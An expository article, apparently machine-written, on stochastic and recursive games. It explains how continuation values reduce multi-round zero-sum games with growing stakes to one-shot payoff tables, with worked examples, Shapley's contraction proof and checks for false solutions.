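# Recursive and stochastic games with variable stakes: reducing many rounds to a one-shot game

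## Background: rounds, stakes and payoff tables

In a stochastic game, the same players play a series of rounds, and their choices in each round affect both what they earn now and what situation they face next. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. In *Recursive Games* (1955), Everett studied a variant in which players receive no payoff until play ends.

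In many such games the stakes change between rounds, often upwards. For example, two gamblers may double the bet after each hand, or two firms may fight over a growing market. Planning the whole game at once is impractical for all but the shortest games, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. When two players have two choices each, a round has four possible outcomes, and ten rounds have more than a million possible histories. Shapley and Everett instead worked one round at a time. They added the value of the play that may follow each outcome to that outcome's payoff, then solved the round as a one-shot game.

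### Solving a single round

A round is one simultaneous choice by all players, with its payoffs and its effect on what comes next. If we ignore that effect for now, a payoff table lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each cell needs only one number, by convention the gain of the player who chooses the row.

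*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) starts with a betting game called Pick-a-Hand. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps what she finds there.

| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

If both players must commit to a single choice, Chooser cannot guarantee herself more than 0, since either hand may be empty. Hider can limit his loss to 1 by always using the left hand. The players close the gap between 0 and 1 by randomising. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one.

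Suppose Chooser picks left with probability p. If the single coin is in the left hand, she gains p on average. If the two coins are in the right hand, she gains 2(1 − p). She doesn't know which case she is in, so she wants to make the smaller of these gains as large as possible. One rises with p and the other falls, so she does best when they are equal. Setting p = 2(1 − p) gives p = 2/3 and an average gain of 2/3 whatever Hider does. Similarly, if Hider uses the left hand with probability 2/3, he loses 2/3 on average whatever Chooser does. This amount, which Chooser can guarantee and Hider can keep her from exceeding, is the value of the game (also called the minimax value). Chooser should pay up to 2/3 of a coin to play.

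Chooser tries for the smaller prize more often because, if she favoured the right hand, Hider would hide one coin in his left.

The method works for any table with rows (a, 0) and (0, b), where a and b are both positive. Chooser equates pa with (1 − p)b, and gets

p = b/(a + b), value = ab/(a + b).

Hider plays the first column with the same probability, b/(a + b). In Pick-a-Hand, a = 1 and b = 2, so the value and both players' probabilities are 2/3. The stake is the number that multiplies every payoff in a round. If the players raise it to 3, then a = 3 and b = 6, so the value triples to 2 and the probabilities stay the same.

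Equalising payoffs does not always work, so one should first check the table for a saddle point, a cell that is lowest in its row and highest in its column. In another example from Karlin and Peres, the rows are (2, 3) and (1, 0), and the top left cell is a saddle point. The row player secures 2 by always playing the first row, and the column player never loses more than 2 if he always plays the first column. The value is therefore 2, and neither player needs to randomise. A row player who equalised payoffs would mix the rows half and half and secure only 1.5.

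John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value, though achieving it may require mixed strategies. A single number can therefore stand in for an entire game, which makes it possible to analyze zero-sum games one round at a time.

When interests are not strictly opposed, each cell needs one payoff per player, and the usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Karlin and Peres prove that in a zero-sum game a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal, so all equilibria have the same payoffs. In other games, payoffs can differ greatly between equilibria. Suppose two friends each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If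 their choices differ, both get nothing. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each friend picks his own favourite with probability 3/4, which gives each an average of only 3/4. The game therefore has no single value for either friend unless we know which equilibrium they will play.

### Adding the future to the table

In a game with more than one round, the state is everything about the present position that affects current payoffs or future play, including the stake. Two histories that lead to the same payoffs and the same prospects lead to the same state.

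The stage game is a round taken alone, with its own payoffs and no future. The continuation value is what the rest of the game is worth to a player from the next state on. Put the two together and the result is the one-shot game, which Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describes as the stochastic game played once, with the evaluation of the new state added to the payoff. Where chance helps to pick the next state, the players add an average. In symbols, if the current state is k and the players choose i and j, the entry in the table is

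g(k, i, j) + Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) v(k′).

Here g is the current payoff, q is the probability that the next state is k′, v(k′) is the continuation value from that state, and the sum is over all possible next states.

A two-round version of Pick-a-Hand shows how much the added term can matter. Chooser and Hider play once for the coins in the table above. If Chooser finds the single coin in the left hand, they play a second and final round at stake 3. Otherwise, the game ends.

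We can work backwards from the second round, which is worth 2 to Chooser at stake 3, as calculated above. So finding the left-hand coin in the first round is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to her, and the other cells don't change.

| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

With a = 3 and b = 2, the formula gives a value of 6/5, and each player now uses left with probability 2/5 instead of 2/3. The left hand now holds the larger prize, so Hider uses it less often and Chooser has to pick right more often.

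If Chooser ignores the second round and plays the stage game, she picks left with probability 2/3. Hider can respond by always holding two coins in his right hand. She then finds them one time in three, for an average of 2/3, and the second round never happens. She could have secured 6/5, so she gives up almost half. Hider loses even more if he makes the same mistake. If he uses his left hand with probability 2/3, Chooser picks left every time and averages 2/3 × 3 = 2, when he could have held her to 6/5.

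Ignoring later rounds is a mistake only when the players' choices can influence them. If the second round took place after every outcome of the first, each of the four cells would go up by 2. The value would also rise by 2, to 8/3, but the best play would still be to choose left with probability 2/3, because adding the same amount to every cell gives neither player a reason to change strategy. This holds even if the later rounds have far higher stakes than the present one.

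Future rounds can matter even when the stakes stay the same. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example in which player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. If they choose top and left, player 1 gets 0 and the players choose again in the next round. If they choose top and right, or bottom and left, player 1 gets 1 in that round and every later one. If they choose bottom and right, player 1 gets 0 in that round and every later one.

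The one-round game is a matching game with value 1/2, in which player 1 mixes half and half. With two rounds to go, the top-left cell contains 0 now plus 1/2 for the remaining round, the two winning cells contain 2, and the bottom-right cell contains 0. The value of that table is 8/7, or 4/7 per round, and player 1 should play top with probability 4/7. Renault's general formula gives 21/34 per round (about 0.62) for three rounds, and the average climbs towards 1 as the game gets longer. If player 1 kept mixing half and half, as in the one-round game, they would secure only 1/2 per round at any length, because player 2 can play right in the first round and make player 1 equally likely to win every round or lose every round. In a long game, that is about half of what player 1 could secure by playing optimally.

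### Where the method comes from

Shapley's model has two players with opposed interests, finitely many states, and a payoff in every round. After every pair of choices there is also some chance that the game stops. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets out why that last condition does so much of the work. If no payoff is larger than M in size, and the chance of stopping is never below s, then the expected total cannot exceed

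M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

If each round pays at most 2 coins and the game has a one-in-four chance of stopping after each round, the expected total payoff is at most 8 coins, however long play might last. Shapley proved that such a game has a value and that each player has an optimal stationary strategy, one that depends only on the current state, not on how the players reached it.

This leaves out games with no chance of stopping. Their total payoffs may grow without limit, so one must choose what the players maximise, such as the long-run average payoff per round. Dean Gillette studied such games in 1957. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic game*, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that they all have a value. The bound M/s also requires a largest payoff, M. A game with finitely many states has one, but a stake that can double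 indefinitely creates a new state at every doubling, so no M exists.

Everett's recursive games, published in 1957, differ from Shapley's games in that the players receive nothing until play ends. Play may never end, so the rules must also state the payoff for endless play. Domanskii notes in *Recursive game* that any game of Shapley's kind can be turned into a recursive game, but that the possibility of endless play generally makes recursive games harder to analyse. Everett's theorem is correspondingly a little weaker than Shapley's on strategies. The value exists, but stationary strategies may only get within a chosen small amount, epsilon, of it, so they are called epsilon-optimal. The model also does not directly cover endless games with payments during play.

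Both theorems concern two players with opposed interests. The theory of endless games is less complete when the players' interests are not opposed. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that an equilibrium payoff always exists for two players. With three or more players, existence has been proved only for special classes of games. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) calls the general question one of the main open problems in game theory.

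### What can go wrong in the reduction

To use the method, one has to know how to build the one-shot game and when its solution is also correct for the whole game. Building it is easy in the two-round example, because one can start from the last round. Without a last round, the continuation values in the table depend on the solutions computed from it, so one has to find values that are consistent with the solutions they produce.

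A strategy can be optimal in every round's one-shot game without being optimal in the whole game. Suppose a single player can, in each round, either collect 1 coin and end the game or wait at no cost. The game is worth 1. In the one-shot game, collecting pays 1, and waiting pays 0 now plus a continuation value of 1, so the two choices tie. Waiting is therefore optimal in every round's one-shot game, but a player who always waits never gets anything.

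Milnor and Shapley (1956), in *On Games of Survival*, found the same problem in games where two gamblers with limited money replay a zero-sum game until one of them is ruined. They called a strategy locally optimal if it plays optimally in each round's one-shot game, and gave examples in which such a strategy fails in the game as a whole. One of their examples also has a strategy that is optimal overall but not locally optimal, because it does not fully exploit the opponent's mistakes.

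So it matters what one wants from the reduction. In the waiting game it gives the exact value but still allows a worthless strategy. When players' interests partly agree, there may be no single value to carry back. If the two friends above are to play their A-or-B game tomorrow, today's table depends on which equilibrium they expect then, and a different expectation can make different behaviour sensible today. Coalitions are also harder to handle. The worth of a coalition is the total its members can secure by acting as one, and Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) have extended a cooperative solution from single games to stochastic ones. But the choices of a coalition and of the people outside it also affect the state, so one cannot in general find its worth by solving each stage game separately and adding the results.

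## Building the one-shot game when play is sure to stop

In Shapley's model, play eventually stops with probability 1, even if nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. A single-state game is enough to show how the calculation works. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and each cell shows what the row player wins from the column player.

| | Left | Right |
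|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, game ends | 0, game ends |
| Bottom | 0, game ends | 1, game repeats with probability 1/2 |

The stage game has a = 3 and b = 1, so the formula ab/(a + b) gives a value of 3/4, and the row player picks Top with probability 1/4. These figures leave out the chance to play again after Bottom and Right.

### The procedure

1. List the states.
2. For each state, write the stage payoff for every pair of choices.
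3. For every pair of choices, write the chance of each next state. If these chances add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the game stops.
4. Multiply each next state's continuation value by its chance, and add the total to the stage payoff.
5. Solve the resulting table for its value and for each player's probabilities, checking first for a saddle point.
6. Put the new values into step 4 and repeat.

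The first three steps describe the game and need doing only once. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* illustrates them with a single decision maker. A country's technology is at a high, medium or low level, which earns it 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year, and each year the country invests 2, 1 or 0.5 billion. The three levels are the states, and the payoff is the year's earnings minus the investment. At the medium level, investing 2 billion gives a payoff of 4 billion and raises the country to the high level with probability 3/5; otherwise it stays at medium. If it invests 1 billion, it always stays at medium. If it invests 0.5 billion, it drops to the low level with probability 3/5.

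### Working back from a known last round

Working back from a known last round, as in the two-round version of Pick-a-Hand, is called backward induction. It also solves the country's problem if the number of years is fixed.

In the last year, the country should invest as little as possible, which leaves it 9.5, 5.5 or 1.5 billion depending on its level. Suppose it is at the medium level with two years to go. Investing 2 billion is worth 4 + 3/5 × 9.5 + 2/5 × 5.5 = 11.9 billion over the two years. The same calculation gives 10.5 billion for the middle investment and 8.6 billion for the smallest. The country should therefore invest the most in the first of these years and the least in the second.

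With two players, each step requires solving a table instead of picking the largest number. Renault gives a short proof that this is correct. Suppose the one-shot game for the first round has value v. The row player can guarantee at least v by using her optimal mixture in that round and playing optimally afterward. The column player can keep her from getting more than v in the same way, so v is the value of the whole game.

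Suppose play in the game above must end after a fixed number of rounds, even if the players would otherwise repeat. With one round left, the value is 3/4. With two left, the Bottom-Right cell contains 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1.375, and longer games are built the same way.

| Rounds left | Bottom-Right entry | Value | Probability of Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0.943 | 0.314 |
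| 3 | 1.471 | 0.987 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 1.494 | 0.997 | 0.332 |

The row player's best mixture changes as the end approaches, so the number of rounds left is part of the state.

Often the state has to include more than the number of rounds left. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler that Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler first studied in the 1960s. In a simple version, the smuggler has three nights to move one shipment, and the inspector can search on only one of them. She gains 1 if she ships on a night without a search, and 0 otherwise. The state consists of the number of nights left and whether the inspector still has his search.

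Once he has used his search, she is sure to get 1. If he still has it on the last night, he searches and she gets 0. With two nights left and the search unused, they play a matching game in which she gains 1 if she ships on the night he doesn't search, so the value is 1/2. These continuation values give the table for the first of three nights.

| | Inspector searches | Inspector waits |
|---|---|---|
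| Smuggler ships | 0 | 1 |
| Smuggler waits | 1 | 1/2 |

If she ships with probability p, she averages 1 − p when the inspector searches and p + (1 − p)/2 when the inspector waits. The two averages are equal at p = 1/3, which gives a value of 2/3. The inspector's probability of searching is also 1/3.

### When no round is known to be the last

When there is no last round, a game with one state has a convenient property: if the players repeat it, they face exactly the same prospects as before. The continuation value must therefore equal the value of the game itself. Calling that value v gives the one-shot game

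| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 + v/2 |

and the formula for such tables requires

v = 3(1 + v/2) / (4 + v/2).

Multiplying out gives v² + 5v − 6 = 0, whose roots are 1 and −6. The root −6 is spurious because the formula holds only when both diagonal entries are positive, and v = −6 would make the Bottom-Right entry −2. The table would then have a saddle point at Top-Right and a value of 0, not −6. With v = 1, the Bottom-Right entry is 1.5, the value is 3 × 1.5/4.5 = 1, and the row player picks Top with probability 1.5/4.5 = 1/3. The column player picks Left with the same probability.

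A row player who ignores the future picks Top a quarter of the time, and she can expect only 3/4 if her opponent always plays Left. If the column player ignores the future, he plays Left a quarter of the time, and she can take advantage by always playing Bottom. Her expected winnings w then satisfy w = 3/4 × (1 + w/2), so w = 1.2, though he could have held her to 1.

### Shapley's theorem and its proof

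Suppose the chance of stopping is at least s > 0 after every pair of choices in every state. Shapley proved that exactly one set of continuation values is a fixed point, meaning that the one-shot games built from it have those same values. They are also the values of the whole game from each state. A player can play the whole game optimally by using an optimal mixture from the current state's one-shot game in every round. The proof, which Kalogiannis sets out in modern notation, has four steps.

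**Changing the entries of a table by at most d changes its value by at most d.** The row player's optimal mixture in the old table earned at least the old value against every column. No entry has fallen by more than d, so the same mixture earns at least the old value minus d in the new table, and the new value cannot be lower than that. The same argument starting from the new table shows that the old value cannot be more than d below the new one. In the example, raising the Bottom-Right entry by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5, raises the value by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1.

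**Calculating one-shot values brings different guesses closer together.** Let v be any list of continuation values, one per state. Building and solving the one-shot game in each state k gives a new list,

T(v)(k) = val[ g(k, i, j) + Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) v(k′) ],

where val means the value of the table with these entries. This rule for turning one list into another is the Shapley operator. Now take two lists, v and w, that differ by at most d in any state. The chances of the next states add up to at most 1 − s, so the entries in the two sets of tables differ by at most (1 − s)d. By the previous step, their values differ by no more than that. If ‖v − w‖ stands for the largest difference in any state, then

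‖T(v) − T(w)‖ ≤ (1 − s)‖v − w‖.

In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman derives the corresponding inequality for a single decision maker from two properties that also hold for tables. Raising continuation values never lowers the result, and adding a constant c to all of them raises the result by at most (1 − s)c. Since w lies between v − d and v + d in every state, the result for w is within (1 − s)d of the result for v.

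**There is exactly one fixed point.** When T is applied repeatedly to any starting list, each change is at most 1 − s times the one before. The changes therefore add up to a finite amount, and the lists converge to a fixed point. If there were two fixed points a distance D apart, applying T would leave both unchanged. But T must also bring them within (1 − s)D of each other, so D must be 0.

In the example, starting from a guess of 0 gives 0.75, 0.943 and 0.987, and starting from 100 gives 2.83, 1.34 and 1.07. Both sequences approach 1. The stopping chance is essential, since Sorin gives a game without stopping or discounting in which every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

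**Playing the one-shot solutions is optimal in the whole game.** Suppose the column player promises to pay the row player 1 coin if the game is still running after ten rounds, and play then ends. Working back from that payment gives each of the ten rounds the one-shot table with 3 and 1.5 on the diagonal, so the row player secures 1 by picking Top with probability 1/3 every time. Without the promise, she loses at most 1/1024 of a coin on average, because the game lasts beyond ten rounds with probability at most 1/1024 and payoffs after the tenth round can only help her. The same strategy and argument work for any number of rounds, and the possible loss shrinks toward zero as that number grows, so she secures 1 in the original game.

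The general proof uses the fixed-point value of the state reached as the promised payment. If M is the largest absolute payoff, cancelling the promise after t rounds and playing on lowers the player's expected total by at most 2(1 − s)ᵗM/s, which tends to zero as t grows. The same argument works for the column player. It fails in the earlier game where a player can collect 1 coin or wait for ever. A player who always waits is certain to still be playing after any number of rounds, so the whole apparent value of waiting comes from the promised payment.

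### Stopping chances and discount factors

In many applications, players expect play to continue but give later payoffs less weight. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. In *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, for example, it measures how much next year's payoff counts in a farmer's decision now.

If the game stops with the same probability s after every pair of choices, an entry of the one-shot game is

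current payoff + (1 − s) × expected continuation value if play goes on.

If the game never stops but the players discount, the entry is

current payoff + β × expected continuation value.

These are identical when β = 1 − s. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley wrote about stopping chances, while later work mostly studied the equivalent discounted games. The example above would be equivalent if play always repeated after Bottom and Right, with each new round counting half as much as the last. If a game has both a stopping chance and discounting, the continuation probability and the discount factor multiply. With a 0.9 chance of continuing and a discount factor of 0.95, the continuation value is weighted by 0.855. A growing stake multiplies this weight by a factor greater than 1.

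The stopping chance can differ between cells. We can set β to 1 minus the smallest stopping chance and treat any extra chance of stopping as a move to a state where every later payoff is zero. The equivalence holds only for average payoffs. The total payoff is more uncertain in a game that may stop at any moment than in a discounted game that goes on, even if the two have the same value.

Some authors also multiply every payoff by 1 − β, so that the result is a weighted average per round instead of a total. Renault writes λ for 1 − β. In the game of his discussed earlier, where only top and left lead to another choice and winning or losing is permanent, the discounted value is 1/(1 + √λ). If β is 3/4, λ is 1/4 and the value is 2/3 per round, or 8/3 in total after dividing by λ. A table that mixes the two conventions will give a wrong answer because the current payoff and the continuation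 value are on different scales.

### How many repetitions are enough

Repeating the calculation until the values settle is called value iteration. If it starts from 0, the estimate after n repetitions is the value of the game cut off after n rounds. The payoffs cut off are worth at most (1 − s)ⁿM/s on average, which bounds the error. To get within ε of the true value, it is therefore enough to repeat

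n ≥ ln(M/(sε)) / ln(1/(1 − s))

times. In the example, M = 3 and s = 1/2, so 10 repetitions guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. If the largest payoff is still 3 but the smallest stopping chance is 0.1, the number rises to 76. At 0.01 it is 1,026.

These numbers are often pessimistic. The fourth estimate in the example is already within 0.003 of the true value, because each repetition multiplies the error by 2/(8 + v), where v is the previous estimate. This is between 2/9 and 1/4 as v goes from 1 to 0, well below the guaranteed 1/2. One can stop early by watching how much the estimates change. From the inequality in the proof, it follows that

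remaining error ≤ (1 − s)/s × last change.

With s = 1/2, the error is no larger than the last change in the estimate. The fourth repetition moves the estimate from 0.9872 to 0.9972, a change of just under 0.01, so four repetitions guarantee an error below 0.01. The strategy is equally good, since a row player who always uses the fourth table's probability of Top, 0.332, secures 0.997.

Another example from Raghavan shows that the guarantee can also be exact. The game has two states, and the column player alone decides which state comes next.

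| | Left, then state 1 | Right, then state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 3 | 4 |
| State 1, Bottom | 7 | 0 |
| State 2, Top | 4 | 1 |
| State 2, Bottom | 0 | 5 |

With a discount factor of 1/2, the values are 6.5 in state 1 and 5.5 in state 2. The estimates for state 1 are 3.5, 5, 5.75 and 6.125, so the error halves each time. The strategies reach their final form much sooner, because the estimates for the two states differ by exactly 1 from the first repetition on. The second set of tables therefore already gives the right probabilities.

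The column player chooses the next state, but his best mixture is still half and half in both states, as in the stage games. The row player has to adjust hers, playing Top with probability 15/16 instead of 7/8 in state 1, and 9/16 instead of 5/8 in state 2. Moving to state 2 helps the column player, which makes Right more attractive to him, so she has to make Right less profitable in the current round. His mixture need not change because his choice of column adds the same future value whichever row she picks.

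Several methods need fewer repetitions. One, by Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, solves the one-shot games, works out what both players would get by using the resulting mixtures for ever, and takes the results as the next continuation values. In the 3-0-0-1 example, both players start with a probability of 1/4, and repeating that for ever is worth 24/23, or 1.043. The next estimate is 1.00006. The method resembles Newton's method for solving equations and also does not always converge, whereas Shapley's slower procedure converges in every game that meets his condition. Michèle Breton tested the faster method on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, and Raghavan reports that it was the fastest whenever it converged.

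A small change to the example also shows why repetition is needed. Raghavan considers the same payoffs with a discount factor of 1/2, but lets the game continue after Top-Left as well as after Bottom-Right. The one-shot table then has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on its diagonal, and the value is (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.07. This value is irrational, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce it from the whole numbers and fractions in the game. The value of the 3-0-0-1 game is a whole number only because its quadratic equation happens to have whole-number roots.

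In some games, though, one can compute the exact answer directly. When only one player's choices affect the next state, as in the two-state game above, the other player's probabilities never multiply the unknown continuation values. The conditions for an optimal strategy are then linear, so solving one linear program gives both the values and the strategies.

### How a missing state variable shows itself

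All these results assume that the state leaves out nothing about earlier rounds that still matters.

If a state would need two different continuation values, its description is missing something. In the smuggling game, the state must include whether the inspector has used his search as well as the number of nights left, because the continuation value with two nights left is 1 if he has used it and 1/2 if he hasn't.

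Averaging the two values makes the error harder to see. Suppose the smuggler puts 3/4 in both cells where she waits.

| | Inspector searches | Inspector waits |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler ships | 0 | 1 |
| Smuggler waits | 3/4 | 3/4 |

This table has a saddle point at which she waits on the first night and expects 3/4. But an inspector who knows she will wait can save his search, which leaves her with 1/2. The game's true value to her is 2/3. One can catch this kind of mistake by fixing the calculated strategy and finding the opponent's best reply in the full game, where the opponent can use everything that has happened. If the reply leaves the player with less than the calculated value, and the arithmetic is right, the state is incomplete.

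Adding the missing variable to the state solves the problem but requires more tables. With 30 nights and up to 10 searches, the smuggling game has a few hundred states. In principle, the whole history can serve as the state, but that loses most of the simplification the reduction was meant to provide.

The usual recursion works only if both players know the current state, as Sorin points out in *Classification and Basic Tools*. Ferguson, Shapley and Weber (2002), in *Notes on a stochastic game with information structure*, study a problem that circulated at a game theory workshop in 1970, in which play moves between several games and the players do not know precisely which one they are in. The same difficulty would arise if the smuggler could send several shipments and the inspector did not learn what had happened on a night without a search. The inspector would not know how many shipments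 remained, so he would not know which table to solve.

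## Taking a growing stake out of the calculation

Shapley's proof does not cover games in which the stake can keep doubling forever. But when everything in the game grows in proportion to the stake, one table can replace the separate tables for each stake.

### Why one table is enough

From here on, s is the current stake, not the chance of stopping. Suppose that every payoff is proportional to s, and that the next stake is s times a factor that does not depend on s. Suppose also that the players have the same choices, with the same chances of each next state, at every stake. Playing at stake s is then like playing at stake 1 with coins that are each worth s. A player can copy any strategy from one game to the other. Each history keeps its probability, and every payoff in it is s times as large, so

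V(s) = s V(1).

The one-shot game leads to the same result entry by entry. Let β be the discount factor, c the chance that play continues, and G the factor by which the stake grows. If an outcome pays g at stake 1, its entry at stake s is

s g + β c V(Gs) = s [g + β c G V(1)].

Every entry contains the factor s. We can therefore take it out, solve the table at stake 1, and multiply the value by s afterward. The players' probabilities are the same at every stake. Growth affects the table only through the number that multiplies V(1), which is the growth factor

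m = β × c × G.

In the 3-0-0-1 game, play continued with probability 1/2 after Bottom and Right, at an unchanged stake. Suppose instead that play continues with probability 1/4 and the stake doubles when it does. Without discounting, m = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, so the Bottom-Right entry is again 1 + v/2. The value at stake 1 is still 1, and the row player still picks Top with probability 1/3. At stake 64, the value is 64 and her strategy is the same.

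Different games can have the same growth factor. A discount factor of 0.95, a 0.6 chance of continuing and a stake that grows by half give m = 0.855, the same weight as in the earlier example with a constant stake and a 0.9 chance of continuing. The risk still differs. If both players use their optimal mixtures, the row player's winnings in the 3-0-0-1 game have a standard deviation of 1.20 coins when the stake is constant and 1.55 when it doubles.

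If the growth is random, m is the discount factor times the average growth factor. Suppose the stake doubles or halves with equal probability. After many rounds a typical stake is close to where it began, but the average growth factor is 1.25, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives m = 1.125. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, found the same rule for a single decision maker whose discount factor varies at random. If the draws are independent, only the average discount factor matters, and individual draws can exceed 1.

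If m is below some fixed number less than 1 in every cell, the contraction proof and its error bound still hold, with that number replacing Shapley's chance of continuing.

### When the growth factor is above 1

A growth factor below 1 is enough for the method to work, but the method can work without it. Suppose that play always continues after Bottom and Right, and the stake always doubles. Then m = 2, and the table at stake 1 is

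| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 + 2v |

The value must satisfy v = 3(1 + 2v)/(4 + 2v), or 2v² − 2v − 3 = 0. The positive root is (1 + √7)/2, about 1.82. The row player picks Top and the column player picks Left, each with probability 0.61.

This is the true value because the column player can end the game by choosing Left. If he does so with probability 0.61, play continues with probability at most 0.39, whatever the row player does. The stake doubles when play continues, so the average stake still in play is at most 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 times the previous round's. Any payment set for a later round is proportional to the stake then, so its average size shrinks to zero as the round gets more distant. The row player's choice of Top limits the average stake in the same way, so both players' guarantees hold.

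Shapley's contraction argument fails here, because guesses of 0 and 0.1 for v give results of 0.75 and 0.857, which are slightly farther apart than the guesses. But repeating the calculation from 0 gives 0.75, 1.36, 1.66, 1.77 and 1.81, which approach the right answer.

### False solutions

Now take a game that pays only when it ends at Top-Left, and pays 0 if it never ends.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
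| Top | 1, game ends | 0, game ends |
| Bottom | 0, game ends | 0, game continues at double the stake |

The equation v = 2v/(1 + 2v) has two solutions, 0 and 1/2, but only 0 is the value of the game. If the column player always chooses Right, the row player gets nothing, whether they end the game or continue for ever.

Starting the calculation from different guesses can reveal the problem. A guess of 0 stays at 0. A guess of 0.01 gives 0.020, 0.038 and 0.070, and continues toward 1/2. A guess of 100 gives 0.995, 0.67 and 0.57, and also approaches 1/2. The two limits show that the equation has at least two solutions, though most guesses here lead to the wrong one, 1/2.

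Starting from 0 is the safe choice if no payoff is negative and endless play adds nothing. The row player can then guarantee herself at least each estimate in the full game, since payoffs after the cut-off can only help her. If the estimates converge, the column player can keep her from getting more than the limit by playing optimally in the table built from it. This argument does not apply when payoffs have mixed signs.

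The other check is to calculate the average stake under the proposed strategies. For v = 1/2, both players mix half and half, so play continues with probability 1/4, the average stake halves every round, and the row player earns 1/2. The problem appears when the column player deviates. If he always picks Right, play continues with probability 1/2 and the stake doubles, so the average stake stays at 1. After ten rounds, the row player has a 1/1024 chance of still being in the game, at a stake of 1024. Her supposed guarantee of 1/2 comes entirely from what she expects to win after that point, and the same is true after any number of rounds.

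One should therefore test a calculated guarantee by fixing the player's mixtures and letting the opponent choose the replies that maximize the average stake. If the average stake still shrinks to zero, the guarantee is sound.

When the growth factor is above 1, rounding a small payoff down to zero can change the game's value substantially. Suppose that Bottom and Right pays a hundredth of the current stake before play continues. The value at stake 1 rises from 0 to about 0.505. The column player can no longer choose Right every time, because the row player would answer with Bottom and collect 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on without limit.

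### Several states with different growth rates

With several states, the growth factor can exceed 1 in some of them and errors can still shrink over several rounds. Suppose play alternates between two states, and the stake triples on the way from state 1 to state 2 and falls to a quarter of its size on the way back. An error in the guess for state 2 can triple in the estimate for state 1, but over two rounds any error is multiplied by at most 3 × 1/4 = 3/4.

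The errors shrink in every round if we measure them in different units in the two states. Let one unit be 3.5 coins in state 1 and 1 coin in state 2. An error of one unit in state 2 becomes 3 coins in state 1, or 3/3.5 ≈ 0.857 units. An error of one unit in state 1 becomes 3.5/4 = 0.875 units in state 2. Both factors are below 1, so the contraction proof works in these units. Mathematicians call this measure of error a weighted norm.

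When chance alone moves the state, whether the total stake stays finite depends on how long good and bad times last as well as on the average growth factor. Suppose the factor is 1.2 in good times and 0.6 in bad times, each half the time. If rounds are independent, the average factor is 0.9 and the total stays finite. If good and bad times each last into the next round with probability 0.9, good rounds come in runs, and the average stake eventually grows by about 9% a round. Stachurski and Zhang's general condition is that the product of the factors over some fixed number of rounds must average less than 1 from every starting state. With finitely many states, one can test this with a matrix whose entries are each state's factor times the probability of moving from that state to each next state. The condition holds if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the long-run growth factor per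 round, is below 1.

Stachurski and Zhang apply the test to a macroeconomic model in which the discount factor is 1.02 during a temporary shock, so people value the next period slightly more than the present one. The shock continues into another period with probability at most 0.82, and after it ends the discount factor is permanently below 1. Since 1.02 × 0.82 ≈ 0.836, the condition holds.

In a game, the players' choices also affect how fast the stake grows, so any bound on its growth must hold whatever they do. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, give such a bound for games with unbounded payoffs in which either player can also stop play. They assign each state a weight of at least 1, chosen so that no payoff in that state exceeds a fixed multiple of its weight. They then require that the expected weight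 grow by at most a fixed factor per round, and that this factor times the largest discount factor be below 1. Under some technical conditions on the players' choices, the game then has a value and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

If the stake is never below 1, it can serve as the weight, and payoffs need not be exactly proportional to it. For example, a fixed fee of 5 coins per round would break the rule V(s) = s V(1), but every payoff would still be at most a fixed multiple of the stake in absolute value.

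Feng and Guo prove that the fixed point is unique among continuation values that stay within a fixed multiple of the weights. Without this restriction, uniqueness can fail. For example, suppose a game's payoff is always 0 and it continues with probability 1/4 at double the stake. Its growth factor is only 1/2 and its value is 0, but V(s) = s² also satisfies the equation V(s) = V(2s)/4. The restriction excludes this second solution because it grows faster than the stake.

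If the stake's growth depends on the round, the state must include the round. Balog (2025), in *Some problems in discounted stochastic games*, gives an example with one state in which the weight on a payoff depends on both the round and the choices made. Player 1's payoffs count only if they choose Up in rounds 1 and 3 and Down in rounds 2 and 4. Player 1 secures a total of 14 by following this schedule, but can secure no more than 8 with a stationary strategy.

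### The doubling cube in backgammon

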